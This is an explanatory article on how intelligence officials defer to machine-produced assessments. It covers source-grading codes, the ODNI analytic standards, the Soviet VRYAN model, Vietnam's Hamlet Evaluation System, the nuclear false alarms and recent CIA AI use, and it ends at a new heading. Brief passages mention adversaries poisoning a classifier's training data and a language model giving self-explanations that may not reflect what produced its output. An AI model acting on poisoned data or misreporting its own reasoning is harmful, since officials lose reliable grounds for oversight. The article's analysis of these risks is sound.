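# Decision-makers' deference to information that only a machine can interpret

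## What is information that only a machine can interpret?

Machine-held information is information that a computer system stores or produces in a form that people cannot read or reconstruct for themselves. Examples include a language model's summary of two million intercepted messages, the score a program uses to link two records, and the probability of an attack that a neural network computes from satellite images. Governments increasingly act on such outputs in intelligence and defence, where the subject is usually an adversary who hides his activities. The decision-maker, meaning the official or commander who acts on an assessment, can accept the output or set it aside, but she cannot examine the basis for the claim and judge for herself whether it holds.

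Deference is accepting a source's claim because the source makes it, without weighing the evidence oneself. Intelligence has always involved a good deal of it. In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence at its most basic as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot walk around an enemy's missiles, so both rely on people who recruit sources, photograph sites and intercept messages. Machines have done much of the sensing for decades. Analysts did the sense-making, turning collected information into intelligence assessments, but that work is now moving to machines too.

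### How a conventional claim reaches a decision-maker

Suppose a railway clerk recruited by a case officer reports that a missile brigade has left its base. The officer writes this up and attaches two grades. Defence and security services commonly use the Admiralty Code for such grades, and it has been in wide use since the 1940s (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025).

A NATO standard of January 2003, which Dragos reproduces in a post to a research forum, uses a letter to rate the reliability of a source and a number to rate the credibility of the information. A means the source is tried and trusted, B that it has succeeded in the past but leaves some doubt in the particular case, D that it has been wrong more often than right, and F that nobody has used it before. For credibility, 1 means that other sources confirm the information, 2 that it is probably true, 5 that it flatly contradicts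 earlier reports or the target's known behaviour, and 6 that there is nothing to compare it with. The officer must judge the two independently, so the same usually reliable source can provide information rated B2 one week and B6 the next.

The letter summarises the source's track record. The top number requires corroboration, which is support from a source whose errors are independent of the first source's. A satellite image of empty vehicle sheds would corroborate the clerk, but a second informant who had the story from the clerk would not. The scheme is rough. None of the definitions gives a frequency for "usually reliable", which could mean right six times in ten or nine. The middle numbers measure how well a report fits the target's established behaviour, so a true report of something new will tend to score badly.

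The graded report then goes to an analyst. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, describes the analyst's work as detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, choosing between interpretations, assessing confidence and airing dissent. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets rules for how analysts present the result. The rules date from 2007, and the Director reapproved them in 2015 and June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

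Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources, and it must follow nine standards of tradecraft. Several of these bear directly on machine outputs. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources and methods, and to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. They have to assess plausible alternative explanations, and to name indicators that would change their minds. They also have to express likelihood in fixed terms, each with a range:

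| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst can have high confidence that an event has even odds, as with a fair coin, and low confidence in a judgement that something is very likely. The directive therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The analyst might write that the missile brigade has likely deployed, then add in a new sentence that her confidence is low because the judgement depends on one clerk.

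The companion Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. Analysts must attach a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source. They should cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form, with enough detail for a reader with the right clearance to retrieve it. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which corroborate or conflict with one another. A telephone call also counts as a source, and the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

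In practice, readers of finished reports see less than this system suggests. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the document usually leaves out the hypotheses the analyst considered and the biases she weighed, so the decision-maker gets a compressed version. But the decision-maker can still retrieve the sources and telephone the analyst.

### Three reasons why people cannot read it

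Sometimes people can read each record, but there are too many to read them all. Ewbank (2024), formerly the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation, describes how the agency uses AI to sort, translate and transcribe material so that analysts can get through it all. Its OSIRIS platform uses a large language model to synthesise open-source reporting (material from news, social media and other public sources). A reader who doubts a sentence in one of these summaries can open the articles behind it, but she may have to check several layers of processing, because other AI tools have already worked on the material.

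Quantity is the least serious of the three obstacles because people can check a sample. Suppose a program sifts 400,000 messages and discards all but 200. An analyst who reads 300 of the discarded messages at random and finds nothing of interest can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that under 1 per cent of the discards matter. This check is useful, but it could still miss nearly 4,000 messages that matter, so it is weak if the agency is looking for a single order to fire.

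In other cases, people can read the few sources involved but cannot follow the inference drawn from them. Suppose a neural network takes in forty documents about the missile brigade (rail timetables, fuel purchases, cancelled leave) and estimates the probability of deployment within a week at 0.83. The analyst can read all forty in a morning, but she cannot find out why they led to that estimate. If her own reading brings her to 0.4, she has no opposing argument to examine. Readers of the Soviet VRYAN model of the 1980s, which condensed thousands of data items into one figure for the balance of power, were in a similar position if they saw only the figure. An analyst could satisfy Directive 206 by listing the forty documents in endnotes, but she could not meet the requirement in Directive 203 to separate information from assumptions, because nobody can say what the assumptions were.

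Finally, some knowledge has no readable form. A network might learn from years of sonar recordings to recognise one class of submarine, and the agency might later delete the recordings. Only a very large set of numbers inside the network would remain, and an endnote would have no document to cite. ODNI's Directive 206 defines a source as an originator or a "discrete parcel of data or information", with examples ranging from a person to a tweet. An analyst could cite the network as an originator, much as she would cite a person, but her reader could not read what she cited.

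ODNI has begun to adapt its rules. In December 2024 it issued a new standard for citing open-source and commercial data which, Federal News Network reported, also covers AI-generated reporting, including the outputs of classification models and generative systems. Such a citation identifies the system but does not make its contents legible. A month later, ODNI issued Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which requires agencies to design their AI, "when relevant", so that staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206. Agencies must also keep data traceable from inputs to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Tracing a summary back to its articles is ordinary engineering, but specialists have only approximate methods for finding which records were responsible for something a network learned in training.

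Working systems mix all three. A language model's summary of a thousand articles may contain clauses that look alike but have different origins: one repeats an article, another combines several in a way that nobody can retrace, and a third comes from what the model learned in training and appears in none of the articles.

### Weights and embeddings

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It turns an input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers. A training program, not an engineer, sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and does this again an enormous number of times. A large model has many billions of weights. What it has learned about submarines, for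 example, is spread across them, and in general nobody can identify which ones hold a given fact.

The network can also compute a list of numbers, called a vector, for each record it processes. A vector that represents a record's content is called an embedding. Training tends to give similar vectors to records with similar meanings. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the principle.

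| Record | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A: "Convoy left depot overnight" | (3, 4, 0) |
| B: "Trucks departed base after dark" | (4, 3, 0) |
| C: "Minister opened trade fair" | (0, 3, 4) |

Cosine similarity, a common measure of likeness, is calculated by multiplying two vectors position by position, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each vector here has length 5 (for A, the square root of 9 + 16 + 0). For A and B, the products are 12, 12 and 0, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For A and C, the products are 0, 12 and 0, so the similarity is 12/25, or 0.48. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would link A with B but not with C. Agencies want tools of this kind because they can find connections that a keyword search would miss, such as the one between A and B, which have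 no word in common.

The 4 in the first vector means nothing on its own. Rotating all three vectors together changes the individual numbers but leaves the similarities at exactly 0.96 and 0.48. The information is in how the vectors lie relative to one another, so a person cannot find lorries or night-time by looking at (3, 4, 0) alone.

How much this matters depends on whether the agency has the original texts. An analyst who has both can read them to judge whether they describe one convoy or two convoys on different nights, which the 0.96 score does not settle. If a partner service has shared only the vectors, she has only the score. Specialists can sometimes reconstruct a short text from its embedding with a second network trained for the job, but then somebody has to check whether the reconstruction is accurate.

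### Opaque, unverifiable and secret

Discussions of AI in government often use "opaque," "unverifiable" and "secret" interchangeably, but each can occur without the other two. A system is opaque when a person cannot follow its steps from input to output, even with full access to it. A claim is unverifiable when its user has no independent way to check it before acting on it. Something is secret when somebody who could disclose it chooses not to.

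A translation model can be opaque even if anyone can download it, since nobody can follow its billions of multiplications, but a linguist who knows both languages can check a translated sentence in a minute. A ministry might publish a points system for predicting coups that gives two points for unpaid soldiers and three for a disputed election, and issues a warning at five. A schoolchild could follow every step, but nobody can check in March whether a particular country will have a coup by June. A contractor might sell a ship-monitoring tool but refuse to disclose its rule, which is to flag any tanker whose transponder goes silent for twelve hours near a port under sanctions. Anyone who saw the rule would understand it, and an analyst with tracking data can confirm each flag without knowing the rule.

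The remedies differ accordingly. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that agencies must be able to explain how they reach their conclusions and so cannot treat AI outputs as black boxes. It attributes the problem largely to companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, and calls for new frameworks for sharing insight into the algorithms. Such frameworks would reduce secrecy and give an agency useful information about what data a company trained its system on and where the system is known to fail. But even if the agency owned all of the system's weights, nobody would be able to follow the system's steps.

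Whether a claim can be verified also depends on who is checking it and when. A minister who hears at three in the morning that the brigade has moved may have no way to check, while an analyst with a satellite pass at dawn can. Opacity troubles a decision-maker most when she cannot check the result either. This happens often in intelligence, because adversaries work to conceal the facts that would settle the matter.

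### Relying on a specialist and relying on a machine

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic defence of deference in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). He argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, if she has good reason to believe that someone else has that evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper on the lifetime of certain particles, with ninety-nine authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. They would have had no result if each had refused to believe what he could not check himself. Hardwig therefore held that deference is often rational, and that insisting on thinking for oneself can leave a person with worse beliefs.

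Hardwig's account does not carry straight over to machines, because his chain ends in people who have reasons. Somebody among the ninety-nine did calibrate the detector and could say how. When a network produces 0.83 from forty documents, there may be nobody who has reasons the official could rely on. A defender of the machine can reply that nobody expects a thermometer to have reasons either, and that people trust thermometers because they have proved accurate. This seems right, but the official is then no longer relying on someone else's grasp of the evidence, so she needs evidence that this network is accurate on this kind of question.

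The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined two terms for this difference in "The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods" (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could not come to know all of those elements. The physics experiment was epistemically opaque to each of its authors, though together they could account for it. A large network's inference is currently opaque even to all people collectively.

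The definition is demanding, however, and human experts fail it too. An imagery analyst who recognises a missile canister at a glance often cannot say how she did it, and nobody can find out by examining her neurons. Since she and a neural network are both opaque, any good reason to trust her more must come from the decision-maker's chance to question her, her track record, or some knowledge of her motives.

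A minister can ask an analyst how she knows, what else might explain the evidence, and what would change her mind. Weak answers are informative. A language model will answer the same questions fluently, but its answer is a further output, and it may or may not state what actually produced the first one. Pfaff slips on this point. In support of the view that AI cannot think, she notes that a language model, if asked whether it can reason, will explain that it generates patterns and cannot generate new knowledge. That takes a model's word for what models can do, which is deference to an unverifiable claim. (Her description of analysts' work does not depend on it.)

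Machines compare more favourably with human analysts on track record. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, examines the tests that intelligence services have applied to their own analysis, and finds none of them perfect: whether it met tradecraft standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. An individual analyst also makes few judgements precise enough to score. Engineers can run a network on ten thousand past cases in an afternoon and count its errors, if people have independently established the facts of those cases. The resulting record applies only to one version of the system and one kind of input. If the supplier retrains the network, or the adversary repaints his vehicles, it may again be impossible to judge the system's reliability, which the Admiralty scale grades as F.

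Officials judge human sources and analysts partly by their motives. They discount a source who wants money or an analyst who wants promotion, but they are also reassured that an analyst who bluffs can lose her career. An image classifier has no motive to please officials and no career to lose if it misleads them. The relevant motives are those of the people around it, including the contractor hoping for a renewal and an adversary who may have planted false data in its training set. ODNI's Directive 203 already asks analysts to describe a source's motivation and possible bias, along with the risk of deception. For a machine source, that would mean investigating its builders and its data, because analysts can't assess either from the output alone.

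All of these safeguards apply when one person hands something to another. The case officer grades the clerk's report when passing it on, and the minister questions the analyst when the assessment arrives. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with a real-time exchange in which all three happen at once. An agency that did this would work faster, but it would have to decide again where in the process a person grades a source or questions a judgement.

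## What happened when earlier governments relied on automated intelligence?

Governments acted on computed intelligence long before neural networks became useful. Late in the Cold War, the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, used a computer model called VRYAN to judge whether the United States might attack. Much of what the public knows about VRYAN comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House. The US government declassified the report in 2015 but blacked out many passages, so readers often cannot see who supplied a claim about the model.

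### The VRYAN model

The KGB developed the VRYAN model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. The name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model measured what Soviet officials called the correlation of forces, meaning the overall balance of military, economic and political power between the Soviet Union and the United States. It was mainly meant to identify moments when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first.

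According to the board, the KGB told the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could not assess this balance without a model. Western science was advancing quickly and relations with the United States were becoming more complicated. The Politburo approved the project. An analyst who can estimate a figure without a program will notice when the program gives a very different one. If the KGB's claim was true, it had no estimate of its own to compare with the model's.

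The database held 40,000 elements, each with a weight that set how much it affected the result. The board never saw the elements but understood that the KGB had drawn them from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, with help from economists and military specialists elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee contributed classified figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo a monthly assessment derived from the model.

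VRYAN was less opaque than a neural network, because people chose its elements and wrote its program. A specialist with enough time could presumably have traced a score back to its parts, but a Politburo member with a monthly report could not do this for 40,000 elements. He also had no independent way to check the result, because nobody can measure the correlation of forces directly.

### What the score meant

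The KGB expressed the result as a single number, with the combined power of the United States fixed at 100.

| Score | What it meant for the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score that the model gave by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

Some KGB officers had at first hoped that technological progress would raise the Soviet score. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board's account then has a blacked-out passage, followed by the statement that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of crossing the threshold. Readers cannot tell who made this claim or how that person knew. The board also found no sign that anyone had tied the model to military plans, or that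 the Politburo had planned what to do at a given score. The statement is therefore weak evidence that a score below 40 would have triggered a war.

Because the American figure was fixed, the Soviet score could fall even if the Soviet Union lost nothing. If the score stood at 60 and American power then grew by a third, the new score would be 45 (60 divided by 4/3). A collapse in Soviet industry could produce the same score. The two situations call for different responses, but a reader who saw only the number could not tell which had happened.

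A more serious problem was that the score was a valid warning only if the United States might attack once it gained decisive superiority, as KGB analysts assumed. VRYAN could estimate how close that superiority was, but it could not test that assumption. Even if it had measured the balance perfectly, it could have produced a warning of an attack that nobody was planning.

The Soviet Union had reason to worry about its vulnerability. American analysts ran simulations that approximated VRYAN, and the board concluded from them that Soviet forces caught by surprise could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The simulations covered only nuclear forces, and the people who judged them a fair approximation had not seen the KGB's data. Even if they were accurate about what the United States could have done, they would not show what it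 intended to do.

The board acknowledged that some readers might find it absurd that Soviet leaders would give much weight to a computer model of something so complex. It suspected that the approach appealed to them because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The model appeared scientific, and it put a number on a confusing situation when they were increasingly afraid of a surprise attack. This explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture about people the board could not interview.

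The board also said it did not know how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo's thinking. A classified American estimate from 1988, which the board quotes, called it possible that the model's results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. Neither document identifies a decision that a Soviet leader made because of a score.

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA's historical centre, reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate of world trends, and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. That spring, the Soviet leadership put its intelligence services on alert for a nuclear attack. The timing suggests a link, but Fischer considers the origins of the alert unclear. He describes the estimate as a long-range forecast, which would not normally lead to an emergency. The new Reagan administration's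 hostility and American military operations near Soviet borders could also explain the alert.

### How Operation RYAN fed Moscow's fears

The alert led to Operation RYAN, in which intelligence officers around the world looked for signs that the West was preparing to attack. The board uses the name VRYAN for both this operation and the model, so they are easy to confuse. The model computed the balance of power from statistics, while the operation depended on people who watched buildings, read newspapers and sent cables.

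Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers in two secret speeches in March and May 1981 that their new main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified records, found the speeches in Ukrainian files. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in NATO countries a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers had to find out where leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders were doing. They had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new.

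The National Security Archive considers many of these tasks very poor guides to an attack, but notes that watching missile depots and the officials who made nuclear decisions might have given real warning. The full list was much longer. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses files from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, including a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. These range from troop movements to the state of the White House car park. The KGB earmarked 300 posts for the operation, and in 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree.

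In his comments on these files, Fischer finds no sign that either service ranked the indicators, gave them numerical weights, or decided how many would amount to a warning. He also notes that some indicators mirrored what the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, would do before a war, such as slaughtering cattle in large numbers. A list like this will produce alarms in peacetime. If each of 226 indicators shows something unusual by chance in one fortnight out of fifty, an ordinary fortnight will produce four or five unusual readings. An officer who didn't know this might mistake five chance readings for five separate signs of war.

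The board describes a cycle in which headquarters demanded anything that might bear on war preparations, the stations sent whatever they could find, and headquarters took the reports as support for its fears and demanded more. In March 1984, the KGB's station chief in London ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. His officers had found the story in a British newspaper, but sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent cable after hearing a BBC report. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched an item on the list, and headquarters praised this report as especially interesting.

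The London officers who worked on these reports did not believe that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But they kept sending the reports, usually without context and, as was customary in KGB field reporting, without a specific source. Without sources, a reader in Moscow could not tell when an urgent cable repeated a newspaper article. The cables also did not corroborate one another, because their errors were not independent: all of them were attempts to satisfy the same request from headquarters.

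Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who wrote that the Politburo's daily briefing books used information from Operation RYAN. The board adds that even innocuous stories from open sources entered the database, but it gives no evidence that the blood drive, or any similar item, ever changed the model's score.

The account of the London station comes largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence. He called the process a vicious circle of collection and assessment. The East German files support his account of the programme's design and show that its managers also had doubts. Schaefer and colleagues report that in August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told Markus Wolf, his East German counterpart, that the indicators needed revision and that the services risked being deceived. Wolf added that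 they must keep checking whether developments really amounted to a crisis. The operation nevertheless continued into 1989, long after the superpowers had begun negotiating missile reductions.

### The dispute over the 1983 war scare

How dangerous this was depends on how the Soviet Union reacted in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The board called the Soviet response unparalleled in scale. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and Soviet commanders suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. The board had little doubt that Soviet officials were genuinely worried, but it found it hard to gauge how worried they were because American intelligence had detected no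 large-scale preparations for war.

Cold War historian Simon Miles rejects much of this. His *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) argues that Operation RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time of the exercise and that Warsaw Pact observers watched it calmly. In the summary of an earlier talk, Miles describes the operation as a research and development project on using computers in intelligence analysis. The East German files give his view some support. The Stasi did not begin systematic collection for the operation until 1985, and Wolf warned that Soviet plans for computer applications might never be carried out. But the KGB's London station had its instructions by February 1983, regardless of whether the computers were ready.

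Other sceptics suspect that Moscow exaggerated its fear to turn Western opinion against new American missiles. In an article disputing the war scare, the online security policy outlet War on the Rocks (2021) quotes Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser. McFarlane said in 1988 that the president saw Gordievsky's reporting in the context of a Soviet "war-scare" campaign against the missiles and his defence policy. This is good evidence of how Reagan understood the reports, but it does not establish what Soviet leaders believed.

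The National Security Archive maintains that the fear was real and reached the Politburo, but accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. Fischer, who had concluded in 1997 that the war scare was genuine, later wrote that the stark tone of the KGB cables had mesmerised him and other commentators. The Stasi files led him to the more moderate view that Soviet leaders were nervous but far from panic. According to one document he cites, Andropov told the East German security minister in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Andropov thought they wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way, though he added that he might be wrong.

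If Miles is right, VRYAN is a weaker example of deference to a machine than the board's account implies, because the computers may have had little to do with the alarm. The board may also have been describing a different system, since a working model of the economic and military balance could have existed alongside an unfinished system for tracking indicators. The evidence for the cycle of alarming reports is stronger than the evidence that leaders acted on a computed score, because several sources describe headquarters requesting and receiving such reports.

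### The American analysts who dismissed the scare

American analysts had no model like VRYAN for judging Soviet intentions, but the board harshly criticized their work too. In formal estimates in May and August 1984, they said they strongly believed Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war, and they described the talk of war as propaganda. Yet they admitted in the first estimate that they had inadequate information on the leaders' state of mind and had not examined in detail how Moscow might have assessed recent NATO exercises.

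The analysts also explained away evidence that did not fit. They argued that if Moscow had feared an attack, it would have alerted more than a few air units. But when they had no information about a unit's readiness, they assumed it had not increased, so the apparent absence of a wider alert was partly a product of that assumption. McFarlane found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous. The board warned against this kind of reasoning, called mirror-imaging, which assumes that an adversary sees the world as one does.

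Some people saw the danger. British officials raised the subject with the State Department, where an intelligence officer gave them a sceptical briefing designed, in his own words, to "discourage the British". In June 1984 William Casey, the head of the CIA, sent Reagan a list of unusual Soviet activities prepared by a separate warning staff. He pointed out that many were expensive. The Soviet military had stopped helping with the harvest, for instance, and factories had switched from tractors to tanks. A government that only wanted to frighten foreigners had cheaper ways to do it. Reagan called the events "really scary", but in August the analysts repeated their earlier conclusion almost word for word.

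The board conceded that its confidence came partly from information nobody had in 1984. If the sceptical historians are right, the analysts were closer to the truth than the board allowed. But its complaint about procedure would still be valid, because the analysts had expressed far more certainty than their evidence supported.

The board proposed that on questions of national survival, analysts should replace the single conclusion with a comparative risk assessment. They would set out each major interpretation of the evidence in full and give it two weights: a rough probability that it is correct, such as "two to one", and the harm the country would suffer if it wrongly rejected that interpretation. The board offered three scenarios for 1984. The probabilities and harms in this table are invented to show how the method works.

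| Scenario | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow is using propaganda to slow the American build-up | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Kremlin factions are exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Soviet leaders truly fear a first strike | 0.2 | 50 | 10.0 |

The third scenario is the least likely, but it deserves the most attention. If the United States wrongly believes that Moscow is not frightened, it may hold a provocative exercise and set off a Soviet attack, whereas the opposite mistake may only make some exercises more cautious than necessary.

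An obvious weakness of the method is that someone has to estimate the harm. An official who assigns a large enough number to a remote possibility can make it outweigh everything else. The KGB's own effort rested on the similar reasoning that a surprise nuclear attack would be so terrible that officers had to look for one, however unlikely it was. Used properly, the method would also have required the KGB to consider the opposite scenario, in which the United States was not planning an attack but Moscow believed it was and might start the war itself.

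An adversary could also exploit the method by pretending to be frightened. The board would presumably reply that the propaganda scenario stays on the list, and that policymakers can choose precautions that have few drawbacks if that scenario proves correct. The board thought policymakers would get better estimates only by refusing to accept anything less, and it did not expect any reorganisation of the agencies to produce them.

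During Able Archer, the Americans had no such assessment, but they avoided making matters worse. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet air forces had gone on alert and recommended that American forces not raise their readiness in response. The board judged that he and his colleagues had acted correctly, but out of instinct, because nobody had told them what such Soviet behaviour might mean.

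### The Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam

The United States also turned a political judgement into a computed score. In 1967, its command in South Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure how much of the countryside the government and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, each controlled. American advisers in each district rated the hamlets there every month. With roughly 12,000 hamlets in some 240 districts, an adviser had about fifty to assess. Few advisers spoke good Vietnamese, and many depended on local officials who wanted to look successful.

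The adviser graded each hamlet from A (best) to E on eighteen indicators. Nine covered security, including the strength of nearby Viet Cong units and local defences. The other nine covered government and development, including schools, health care and the economy. A computer in Saigon averaged the grades and produced maps and national totals. Officials counted hamlets graded A, B or C as relatively secure, and at the end of 1967 they could report that about two-thirds of the population lived in such places.

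Averaging a hamlet's grades could hide poor security. If A counts as 5 points and E as 1, a hamlet with D for all nine security indicators and A for all nine others would average 3.5, halfway between a B and a C. An official who read the total would count its people as relatively secure, though the adviser had given the hamlet a D on every security indicator. Officials could in principle look up the separate grades, but a national percentage gave them no reason to check any particular hamlet.

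In 1968 a research team led by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool evaluated the system for the military and judged it broadly sound for tracking national trends. The command introduced a revised version in 1970. Advisers now answered questions that were more factual, such as whether the enemy was active near a hamlet, and the computer calculated the grade. It used Bayesian updating, which adjusts probabilities with each new answer. If advisers would report armed insurgents at night in 80 per cent of E hamlets but only 5 per cent of A hamlets, such a report multiplies the odds of E relative to A by sixteen.

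This made it harder for an adviser simply to award the grade his superiors wanted, but it also made the grade reflect his own knowledge less directly. The designers still had no set of hamlets whose real allegiance had been independently established, against which to test the grades. By the early 1970s, officials were counting more than 90 per cent of the population as relatively secure. South Vietnam's fall in 1975 does not prove the scores wrong, because the cause was a conventional invasion by the North Vietnamese army, which the system was never meant to predict.

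Later researchers have found the data useful despite these problems. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used the data in "The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam" (2009) to study how violence varied with territorial control. In "Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention" (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin studied what happened when the military acted on the scores. The revised system combined answers to 169 questions into a continuous score, which the computer rounded to a whole grade before printing. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could therefore receive different grades, and air planners were more likely to bomb the one with the worse grade.

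Since such hamlets were otherwise alike, Dell and Querubin could compare them to estimate the effect of the bombing. They found that bombing increased Viet Cong military and political activity and weakened local government. This is mainly evidence against bombing as a way to win control of the countryside, and more accurate scores would not have changed that. But it also shows that planners treated similar hamlets differently because of a rounding rule that they could not have noticed from the printed grades.

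### The false missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In three well-known false alarms, officers received a computer warning of nuclear attack and did not act as if it were true. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, and the operators there reported no missiles. The officers concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false, but fighters had already taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

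The second alarm came on 3 June 1980, when displays at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles, indicated that missiles were on their way. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing in ways that made no sense, and displays at different command posts did not agree. NORAD's staff again checked the sensors and found no sign of missiles. Engineers later traced the fault to a cheap computer chip. The system constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

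In both years the officers had independent evidence to check the warning against. The warning came from computers that processed and displayed data, and faults in those computers could not affect the evidence from the radars and satellites. In 1979, an officer who looked only at the display would have had no reason to doubt it, because the training scenario was designed to resemble a real attack. The procedures called for a check with the sensors, so officers did not have to rely on strength of character alone to resist automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence.

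On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles over the horizon. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Specialists watching the satellite images could not see a missile, though the lighting made this difficult. He reported a false alarm, and minutes later the radars still showed nothing. Investigators later blamed the alert on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

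Petrov based his decision on how he expected an enemy to behave, and in interviews years later he said he had been far from certain. His reasoning would have failed if the United States had launched a few missiles to kill the Soviet leadership, an attack Moscow feared at the time. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to decide how to respond to a report of an attack, and nobody knows whether they would have believed it.

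## How do intelligence agencies and armed forces use machine-produced intelligence now?

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had used AI to write an intelligence report with no human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) notes that both the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024, but that this may be the first report that no person helped to write. It is unclear what the report was about, who read it, and whether anyone checked it before it went out. These details matter because a mistake in a warning that one country is about to invade another could do far more harm than a mistake in a daily digest of foreign newspapers.

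Ellis also said that within two years the agency would build "AI co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms. These would help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which cites Politico. The CIA had tested 300 AI projects over the previous year, in areas such as data processing and translation. These were trials, so we can't infer from their number how many of the tools analysts now rely on.

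Ellis stressed that people would continue to make the important decisions. But if an assistant both drafts an assessment and verifies it, it may repeat its own mistake when it checks the draft. A second assistant that runs on the same model would be little better, because its agreement would not count as corroboration. A simpler program that checks whether the quoted words appear in each cited cable would be more useful, though it could not determine whether the inference from those words was sound.

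The CIA's leaders have become bolder in how they talk about AI. In an interview in Fortune (2024), Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, emphasised that "the human analyst has primacy". He also said that an AI tool is most useful when it can search across databases, but the agency keeps many of its databases apart, often for legal reasons. By mid-2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

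### The chatbots that imitate foreign leaders

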